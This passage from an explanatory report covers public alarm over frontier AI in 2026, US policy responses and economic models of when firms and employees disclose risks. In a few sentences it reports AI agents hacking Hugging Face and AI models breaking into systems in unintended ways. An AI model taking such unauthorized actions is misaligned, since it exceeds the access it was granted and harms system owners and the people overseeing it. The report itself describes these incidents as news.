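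Opinion on Twitter also became more critical in ChatGPT's first two months, mainly because more skeptical people joined the discussion. Few individuals seem to have changed their minds. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users. Programmers and mathematicians tended to join early and liked ChatGPT, while people who write for a living tended to join later and were more skeptical. A sudden rise in alarm may similarly come from people who have just heard of a danger rather than from people persuaded by new arguments.

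In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that people increasingly recognize the danger, though two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

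Governments did more. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers that summer, and President Biden issued a broad executive order in October. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) summarizes the order, which, among other things, made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Alarm best explains how quickly this happened, but presidents can revoke executive orders, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025. The European Union's response lasted longer because legislators could add stricter rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which had been in progress since 2021.

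Loss of control over AI remained a secondary theme in the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms described in articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Among American articles that described harm from AI, 37% covered economic, social or environmental harm, 31% misuse, and 20% unsafe or failing systems. When covering unsafe systems, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets focused on poor performance. This difference in coverage may help explain why Republicans in a March 2026 poll were more worried than average that AI would take control of humans.

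### Mythos and the banks

The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model from a leak in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On April 7 the company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organizations and over 40 others so they could repair their software before rivals built similar models.

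That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bank executives in Washington, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders that Friday. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026), the governor of the Bank of England said regulators were studying what the model meant for cybercrime, and the head of Barclays called the threat serious.

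These officials reacted to evidence that the GPT-2 warning had lacked. Programmers had already patched several of the flaws that Anthropic described, and large companies were using the model themselves. The warning also reached bank regulators, whose job included dealing with the harm. They had worried about cyberattacks for years and already made banks hold some capital against them. No agency in 2019 had a comparable responsibility for large volumes of fake text.

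Eight weeks after the announcement, on June 2, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a shift from his hands-off approach. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but criticized the administration for having "belatedly discovered" a need to redo what it had dismantled, according to Newsday.

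Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) found that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety. This suggests that the best explanation for the order is a visible gain in AI capabilities in a field where the government already had strong interests. The companies' interests better explain why it is voluntary and why the review period shrank.

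### Two resignations from Anthropic

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a public letter. He wrote "The world is in peril" and described how hard it was to make an organization's values govern its actions, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. That same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans. The departures made the news, but neither caused a national panic.

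On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a long post on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views the next day, and the count soon passed 150 million. X counts each time the post appears on a screen, so far fewer people read it. Coxon appeared in the major news media, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to take him seriously. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* described a "freakout on Capitol Hill".

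Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had said much the same before. Between the two resignations, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Several other things had also changed:

| | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Led research on safeguards | Worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a model |
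| Wording | "The world is in peril" | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |
| Accusation | Values are hard to put into practice | OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives" |
| Equity | Not prominent in the coverage | Left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested |
| Time until the midterms | About nine months | Eight weeks |

Sharma held the more senior safety job, so expertise in safety can't explain the difference. Coxon may have gained some credibility from having helped build the models he feared. He also named the companies responsible and said what they might cause and when. The date may have mattered less than the rest, since people in Menon and Zhang's experiment did not worry more about job losses when the losses were forecast to come sooner.

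Coxon's forfeited equity can't explain his post's initial spread. He disclosed the forfeiture in an interview the day after he posted, when the post had already passed 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Giving up the equity may have helped him keep people's attention by countering the suspicion that he hoped to profit, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

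Two current Anthropic employees probably helped more, because their seniority made it harder to dismiss Coxon as an unusually anxious junior researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for a slower pace.

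The election gave politicians a reason to respond, and many candidates were already campaigning against data centers. Campaigners had also prepared some of the audience. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reports that an organized effort to spread videos about AI's dangers was under way by April.

The two resignations differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. I can't test this statistically, but based on the timing, I think the break-ins and the colleagues' confirmation mattered more than the equity. Axios described the panic as millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Researchers had published such estimates for years, so the surprise for most readers was probably that people inside the companies believed them.

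### Missing documents and the charge of marketing

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of spreading fear without evidence of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he revealed nothing private about either company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, largely agreed. She wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders who had ignored a danger, and thought such details might already have led to change.

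Coxon made two claims, and the criticism applies much better to the second. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and senior colleagues confirmed this belief within days. He also said that neither company was acting responsibly, which requires evidence of what the companies did. Coxon weakened this claim himself when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. His post was therefore a warning, and the word "whistleblower" in the Axios headline doesn't fit.

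Forlini also objects that Coxon did not say what anyone outside the laboratories should do. However, *"A gamble with our lives"* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Coxon thought agreements between American laboratories to slow down were becoming more practical, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Forlini still credits the post with making it easier for other employees to speak, since they do not need documents to prove their claims.

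Many people suspect that companies warn about their products to advertise them. Researchers made this accusation about GPT-2. After the Mythos announcement, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic was good at "scaring people" when it launched products. Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote that his post was not a marketing stunt.

The charge that Anthropic invented the danger is weak in the case of Mythos. If the company had lied about flaws in every major browser, the people who maintain those browsers would have caught it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes an independent blog on AI, wrote in his post on the restricted release that the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), called the company's approach public-spirited. But a true warning can still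 be good publicity. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge them afterward, so it was also introducing a powerful product to some of the world's largest companies.

General talk of extinction is harder to judge because no maintainer can check it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that such talk distracts the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that a few companies are accumulating. The 2026 political campaigns are some evidence against this. In the two months after Coxon's post, candidates attacked data centers, technology billionaires and their political donations, which suggests that voters could hear about extinction and still resent corporate power. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had also found little sign of distraction among individuals.

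### State laws and failed federal bills

The main American laws on frontier AI came from proposals that predated the alarm of 2026. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Developers of any model that cost over $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose violation led to serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

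No disaster had made it politically dangerous to veto SB 1047. The companies' opposition and Newsom's own doubts explain the veto better than any lack of public concern. Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose report recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill. SB 53 kept the safety plans and the protection for employees but dropped the audits and much of the liability. Anthropic endorsed it, which divided the industry, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto. Since no focusing event occurred in between, the existence of an earlier proposal best explains SB 53, and the main changes were in what the bill required and who opposed it.

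New York's legislature passed Assembly member Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. An existing proposal again explains the law, while the companies' wish for similar rules in both states helps explain its final form. Both states acted against pressure from Washington. Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws he considered onerous, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

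Congress has not passed proposals to restrict AI development or to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and pause other advanced development until a new regulator set safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A more modest bill by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would have a federal agency monitor how companies use AI to do AI research. Neither bill had become law by early December, nor had a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

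The summer's break-ins probably contributed to the timing of the Sanders–Casar bill, but Coxon's post could not have, because it came five days after the bill. The bill's failure is easier to explain, because its sponsors faced a Republican Congress, a president who wanted rapid development, and companies preparing for stock market listings, one of which could value Anthropic at close to $2 trillion.

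### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, three weeks after Coxon's post and five weeks before the midterms, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

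The accord at first had no dates. In October Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. On December 3 it met the six companies, and they agreed on the following deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

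- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies can miss these dates without breaking any law, and the auditors have no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duty to publish their findings. On the same day, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House repeated its assessment that recent AI discoveries about encryption posed no "immediate and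 widespread threat".

Alarm best explains why the accord came in September. Under its text, companies should ensure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, and three of the signers had just disclosed incidents of that kind. The interests of the administration and the companies better explain why it is voluntary, since Trump wanted fast development and the companies wanted to avoid stricter rules. Outside audits were also an old proposal. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed exactly two years earlier, would have made them compulsory.

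The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. It could also make a law less likely, as the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on gene splicing did in the 1970s. But scientists who broke those guidelines could lose federal money, while the companies that signed the accord face no such penalty.

### Data centers, campaign money and the midterms

Voters approved most of the restrictions on data centers that appeared on local ballots in November 2026. Opponents of AI counted the results as a victory, but the Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some measures banned data centers, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato thinks local communities should decide whether to allow data centers, and objects to Sanders citing their decisions to argue for a national ban.

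Local concerns mostly explain these votes. American electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centers accounted for about 40% of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In polls, people objected to data centers mainly because of power bills and water. But concern about AI and data centers extended beyond the places where companies were building them. In Ohio and Texas, two centers of construction, the share of voters who called the subject a crucial or major factor in their vote was close to the national 56%.

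Industry interests explain the campaign money on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including large donations from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants one national framework instead of separate state rules. A rival network, Public First, favors stricter rules. Anthropic gave a reported $20 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to HR NEWS (2026), which summarized an analysis by The Intercept.

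Leading the Future chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent about $8.2 million against him, less than the roughly $13.2 million Public First spent supporting him. He lost the June primary by about four points to a candidate who had Governor Hochul's endorsement and the support of a $10 million campaign by a committee that Michael Bloomberg backed. Bores said the attacks on him had made AI a bigger issue, which is plausible, though a defeated candidate would want to believe it.

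After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. One exception was South Carolina, where a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost.

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's largest donors, including Musk, who spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. Casar called the result the early tremor of an "AI earthquake". The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said her party's message about beating China in AI had failed with voters. Cato concludes that many voters were thinking about AI but that it decided few votes, citing an October poll in which under 1% of respondents called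 AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

Cato's view fits the polls better. The cost of living and Trump's unpopularity are enough to explain the Democrats' victory. Many of the people who credit AI with a large role either campaigned on it or raise money to do so. Their interpretation may affect policy even if it is wrong, because a new member of Congress who believes they won by opposing data centers has a strong reason to keep opposing them.

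### Whether alarm produces bad law

Lorenz predicted that the fear Coxon spread would lead to "terrible policy". Cato is similarly concerned about the pressure to "do something", especially about children's use of chatbots, where it thinks members of both parties could agree on rules that harm privacy and free expression. Kuran and Sunstein argued more generally in 1999 that public alarm can lead to bad policy.

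The Sanders–Casar bill, an example of what these critics fear, would impose long prison sentences for developing something that researchers still define in different ways. Cato suggests that local moratoriums could drive investment abroad. It mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia but offers no evidence that American voters caused that decision.

So far, alarm about frontier AI in the United States has produced few binding rules. California took about 19 months to get from SB 1047 to SB 53, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, with changes, six months after it passed. Both states finished before the alarm of 2026. The quick responses were Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, and two voluntary arrangements under Trump. On this record, alarm leads more often to promises that companies can abandon than to harsh laws. That could change after a disaster, when legislators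 would have less time and more reason to look tough.

The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Trump can veto its bills, and Cato expects more activity in the states, which considered over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions. But a congressional committee can hold a hearing or subpoena a company's documents without the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey has already joked that technology executives will receive a huge number of subpoenas.

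## Theory of when firms and employees reveal risks

Much of what outsiders learn about a product's dangers comes from firms or employees who choose to disclose it. Economists have modeled the firm's decision since the early 1980s, and their earliest result was that, under certain conditions, firms will reveal even bad news when no law requires them to.

### Why silence should look like bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. If the box held three apples, the seller could say "at least three" and charge more than for an unlabeled box. Buyers should therefore assume that an unlabeled box is empty. By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly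 six, so the seller may as well state the true number.

Economists call this process unraveling, and it can happen even with only one seller. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 report theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by reporting. Once they report, the average of those still silent falls to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to report, and this continues down to the lowest grades.

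Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman and a buyer. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. But Milgrom also showed that if the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A firm that runs 40 safety tests and expects journalists to read the results of only three could likewise report the three most favorable.

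The argument also requires people to notice when a firm discloses nothing. Suppose the makers of delivery drones in the drone country have all tested their batteries, and the results are spread evenly from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). Each firm's earnings equal the safety score customers believe it has. If all customers are skeptical of silent firms and disclosure is free, every firm with a result above 0 publishes it. But if a quarter of customers assume that a silent firm is average, the least safe 20% of firms stay silent. Three-quarters of customers value those firms at 0.1 and the rest value them at 0.5, so each earns 0.2. The safest of them would earn the same by publishing, and the others would earn less. Public alarm could therefore increase disclosure just by making more people notice which firms have said nothing.

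Real disclosure doesn't always follow this pattern. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Perhaps the best institutions rely on their existing reputations. If so, outsiders who assume the worst about every silent firm will sometimes be wrong.

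### When disclosure is costly

Publishing a test result usually costs a firm something. The firm may have to pay an auditor, give useful information to rivals, or face lawsuits and new regulation. Smith explains that Verrecchia added such a cost to the model in 1983 and found that firms then disclose only news good enough to justify the cost.

Let v be a drone maker's safety level, c the cost of disclosure, and p a penalty for silence, such as lost customers or a hostile regulator. A firm that discloses earns v − c. If every firm below v is silent, outsiders value a silent firm at the average, v/2, so it earns v/2 − p. The firm that is indifferent between the two satisfies

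v − c = v/2 − p, so v = 2(c − p).

Firms below this level stay silent. Safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the level is also the share of silent firms. Every firm discloses if p is at least c, and none does if c exceeds p by 0.5 or more.

| Situation | Cost of disclosure, c | Penalty for silence, p | Silent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public interest | 0.1 | 0 | 20% |
| Alarm makes disclosure more costly | 0.3 | 0 | 60% |
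| Alarm also makes silence costly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Alarm mostly makes silence costly | 0.15 | 0.1 | 10% |

Alarm can therefore increase or reduce disclosure, depending on whether it raises the penalty for silence, p, or the cost of disclosing, c, by more. After a fatal drone crash, plaintiffs may quote a mediocre battery test in a lawsuit against the maker that published it, which raises c. If city governments refuse to buy drones from companies that publish nothing, p rises. When both rise by the same amount, the share of silent firms stays the same, and someone who only counted disclosures would wrongly conclude that the alarm had no effect.

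As the penalty for silence rises, the safest of the silent firms disclose first and the most dangerous last. In the third row of the table, the penalty has led firms between 0.2 and 0.6 to publish, but the 20% still silent are the ones whose results people most need to know. Many new safety reports may therefore contain little of the most important information.

A fixed cost of disclosure is a simplification, since a worrying result probably attracts more lawsuits than a reassuring one. Suppose instead that the cost is 0.6 for the most dangerous firm and falls steadily to zero for the safest, with no penalty for silence. The average cost is still 0.3, and the share of firms that stay silent falls only slightly, from 60% to about 55%.

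Disclosure can also lower an industry's earnings. When disclosure costs 0.1 and there is no penalty, 80% of the drone makers disclose, and the industry's average earnings fall from 0.50 to 0.42. Their reports change which firms people trust, but not how much people trust the average firm. Smith notes that firms in this model would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Customers might lose a great deal if firms did so.

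### When outsiders don't know what the firm knows

A firm can also withhold bad news if outsiders aren't sure it has any news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing.

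Suppose a quarter of the drone makers have never tested their batteries and have no way to prove it. Disclosure is free. Tested firms with results below 1/3, another quarter of the industry, now stay silent. The untested firms have an average safety of 0.5 and the hiding firms 1/6, so outsiders value a silent firm at 1/3. No hiding firm would gain by publishing, because its own result is lower than that. In general, if a share u of firms is untested, the tested firms below √u/(1 + √u) hide their results. Even when only 4% of firms are untested, one in six of the tested firms can hide.

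Dye's later model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A government could apply this by requiring AI companies to list every safety test they run, without the results. Outsiders could then ask about each missing result, and a company could no longer pretend that it had never run the test.

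*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) shows that public information from other sources can also lead managers to voluntarily disclose more, although many people would expect it to replace what managers say. By analogy, an outside evaluator's report on a model might encourage its developer to publish more.

Smith cites research by Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that these voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often companies forecast poor results. Managers may volunteer bad news because they want a reputation for honesty or fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet. In the drone example, both motives would add to the penalty for silence.

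### Statements that nobody can check

In the models above, firms can withhold the truth but not lie. But many statements about risk, such as "we take safety very seriously", are too vague for anyone to prove false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a listener can't verify a message and the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, the message can credibly reveal at most a range in which the truth lies, even if the speaker knows the exact value.

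Suppose a drone maker wants people to think its batteries are 0.1 safer than they are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it announced a precise number, listeners would subtract 0.1, so the company would add more, and its numbers would soon mean nothing. In the simplest version of the model, the company can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Listeners then estimate its safety at 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message about its safety would be credible. The same is true of a company that always wants to look as safe as possible, which is probably the usual case for a firm selling a product.

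Companies can lie in most of their statements, but a company caught lying may face lawsuits or lose its customers' trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this situation. If the consequences of lying are serious enough, statements can carry more information, so penalties for false safety claims may make true ones more believable.

Grossman considered a different solution for products whose quality buyers can't check before they pay. A seller can offer a full warranty, because everyone will see whether the product breaks. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, and they have reason to suspect a seller who offers less. This works for a car, but it would not work for a catastrophe that did more damage than the company could pay for.

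### Rivals and attackers

A firm's disclosure also affects its competitors. According to Smith, models of competition give very different results depending on their assumptions, especially about whether good news for one firm is good or bad news for its rivals. If a drone maker announces a contract for cheaper batteries, its rivals may cut production, so the firm has good reason to disclose the contract. If it reports that demand for drones is booming, it may attract new competitors, so it may prefer to stay quiet.

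Publishing safety research can help or hurt a firm against its rivals. Evidence that one company's drones are unusually reliable takes customers from its rivals, but a description of how the company achieved this lets those rivals catch up. A firm that reveals a battery fault loses some sales, but it may not lose much ground to competitors, because the fault may affect every company that uses the same supplier and customers will suspect competitors' drones as well.

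Two models from 2026 cover competition over AI, though neither is mainly about safety reports. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies decide whether to advance their AI capabilities or pause while safety research catches up. Companies with equal capabilities can both pause if they are not too far above a safety threshold, but beyond that point they race. A race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities. The companies' choices depend on one another's capabilities, so real companies attempting a joint pause would need reliable information about their rivals. This could give them a reason to disclose more to each other, or to an inspector, than to the public.

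*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines how to release an AI model that is useful for both attack and defense. It draws on research about software flaws, where announcing a fix helps attackers work out the flaw but protects only the users who install the fix. As AI shortens the time attackers need, defenders' only remaining head start may be a newer model than the attackers have. In such cases disclosure can also harm the public, and a company that keeps quiet for a few weeks may be acting responsibly.

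Confidential reporting reduces this cost while still revealing the risk to a regulator. If publishing a result costs a drone maker 0.3 but reporting it privately costs 0.1, and silence carries no penalty, 40% of firms will publish and 80% will report. The regulator will also hear worse news than the public, since the additional reports come from less safe firms.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

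A law that forces firms to publish what they know about their products' risks can discourage them from testing, leaving them with less to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that don't know how dangerous their products are until they pay to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, so testing is worth less to the firm.

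Firms have another reason to test less under a duty to disclose. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect an untested firm of hiding bad results. When disclosure is required and the duty is well enforced, they can conclude that a silent firm has no results, so the firm loses less by not testing.

The effect can be large, as in the drone example. Suppose three-quarters of the drone makers can test their batteries at a cost of 0.1, the rest would have to pay 0.5, and publishing is free. Under voluntary disclosure, a test is worth about 0.22 to each firm, so the first group tests and the second doesn't. Tested firms that score above 1/3 publish, so customers see results from half the industry. If a law instead requires every tested firm to publish, a firm that tests will earn 0.5 on average, the same as an untested firm earns for certain, so no firm pays for a test and customers see no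 results.

This example is exaggerated. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can adjust their prices after a test, so some tests remain worthwhile even under mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure produces more good news, but it leaves some customers buying dangerous products whose makers know the danger. Either system can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for determining which one is.

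They do point out that a duty to disclose would be clearly desirable if the government could also decide perfectly which tests firms must run. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. American mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test it for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. AI regulators have a harder task because the dangers of a new model are less familiar than those of a burning mattress. Under SB 53, a developer that searches less thoroughly for dangerous abilities will have less to report in its published risk summaries. The 1962 drug law avoided much of this problem because a company could not sell a drug without proof that it worked.

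A company's incentive to disclose risks also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and the results are much the same as with no liability. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm its product does. Customers then don't need to know the risk in advance, because they expect compensation. The company still wants to know the risk so it can set its price. If customers can protect themselves, for example by driving slowly in snow, the company has a reason to publish even bad news. However, Polinsky and Shavell consider only harm to customers. If an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and their losses may far exceed what the developer can pay.

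### When an employee speaks up

Employees may know about a danger that the firm would rather hide, but they face a different choice. Unraveling puts little pressure on them, because outsiders rarely know which employees have seen anything worrying and so can't draw conclusions from their silence. A simple rule is that an employee speaks if

m + qB > rL.

Here m is the personal benefit of speaking, such as a clear conscience or public recognition. B is how much the employee values the change that speaking might bring, and q is the chance that people with power will listen and make that change. The chance of retaliation is r, and L is the resulting loss, including pay, shares, legal bills and future jobs.

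Consider an engineer at a drone company with m = 0.1, B = 5 and L = 2, all in millions of dollars.

| Situation | m + qB | rL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people care about drones (q = 0.01, r = 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.50 | Silence |
| The public is alarmed (q = 0.2, r = 0.25) | 1.10 | 0.50 | Speech |
| The company also retaliates more (q = 0.2, r = 0.6) | 1.10 | 1.20 | Silence |

The engineer's knowledge and values are the same in all three rows. With a 25% chance of retaliation, the engineer speaks once the chance of being heard exceeds 8%. Alarm can easily raise it that far, because journalists call back and legislators hold hearings. But a frightened company may also watch its employees more closely. If investors remain enthusiastic and the engineer's unsold shares rise enough to increase L from 2 to 5, the expected loss becomes 1.25 even if the risk of retaliation stays at 25%, and the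 engineer keeps quiet despite the alarm.

Legal protection may not be enough to make an employee speak when few people are listening. Suppose a ban on retaliation lowers r from 0.25 to 0.10 while q is still 0.01. The expected loss falls to 0.20, but that is still more than the benefit of 0.15, so the employee stays silent. Someone who has already left the company and sold their shares might lose only 0.2 from retaliation, and would speak even without the ban. Anonymity also lowers the risk of retaliation, but it may lower q too, because people find it harder to believe a source they can't identify.

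An employee's decision to disclose a risk also depends on colleagues. If ten engineers know about the fault, each may hope that another will take the risk of speaking. After one speaks, the others may feel they have nothing to add. But a second employee who speaks up can also make the first more credible, as when senior colleagues backed Coxon, and a company will find it harder to punish a hundred employees than one. Disclosures by employees may therefore come in bursts, separated by long silences.

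The employee's choice also affects the firm's. If one hidden result in four leaks, and exposure costs the company 0.8 on the drone makers' scale, staying silent carries an expected penalty of 0.2. With a disclosure cost of 0.3, that penalty reduces the share of companies that stay silent from 60% to 20%. Protecting whistleblowers could thus make companies publish more even if few employees spoke. A company could also respond by telling fewer employees about bad results or by running fewer tests.

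### Predictions that records can test

The models predict the direction of several effects, which researchers can check against corporate reports, court files and the histories of individual whistleblowers. The models are too simple to predict how many firms or employees will reveal risks in a given year.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Firms with good safety results publish more than firms with bad ones | Internal documents show that silent firms had equally good results |
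| Alarm increases disclosure where customers or regulators punish silence, and reduces it where disclosure mainly brings lawsuits or new rules | Disclosure changes in the same way in both settings |
| Firms publish more results when outsiders know which tests they ran | A public list of tests makes no difference |
| Claims that outsiders can't check are vaguer than audited ones | Unaudited claims are equally specific and prove equally accurate |
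| Regulators receive worse news in confidence than the public does | Confidential and public reports describe similar risks |
| Firms test less when a law makes them publish results but leaves testing to them | Testing stays the same or increases after such a law |
| Employees speak more often when the public is paying attention and when they have less to lose | Current employees with large unvested shareholdings speak as often as former ones |

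Alarm often follows a gain in capabilities, which also gives firms more risks to report. A rise in AI safety reports after an incident might therefore reflect more dangerous models rather than more openness. Comparing similar firms in places with different disclosure rules would help separate these explanations.

Published reports don't show what a firm left out. Researchers usually learn this from lawsuits, leaks or subpoenas, as they did with the tobacco companies. These sources can establish that a firm concealed a danger but not how common concealment is, because firms that hid something and were never caught leave no such record.

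## What firms have disclosed under public pressure

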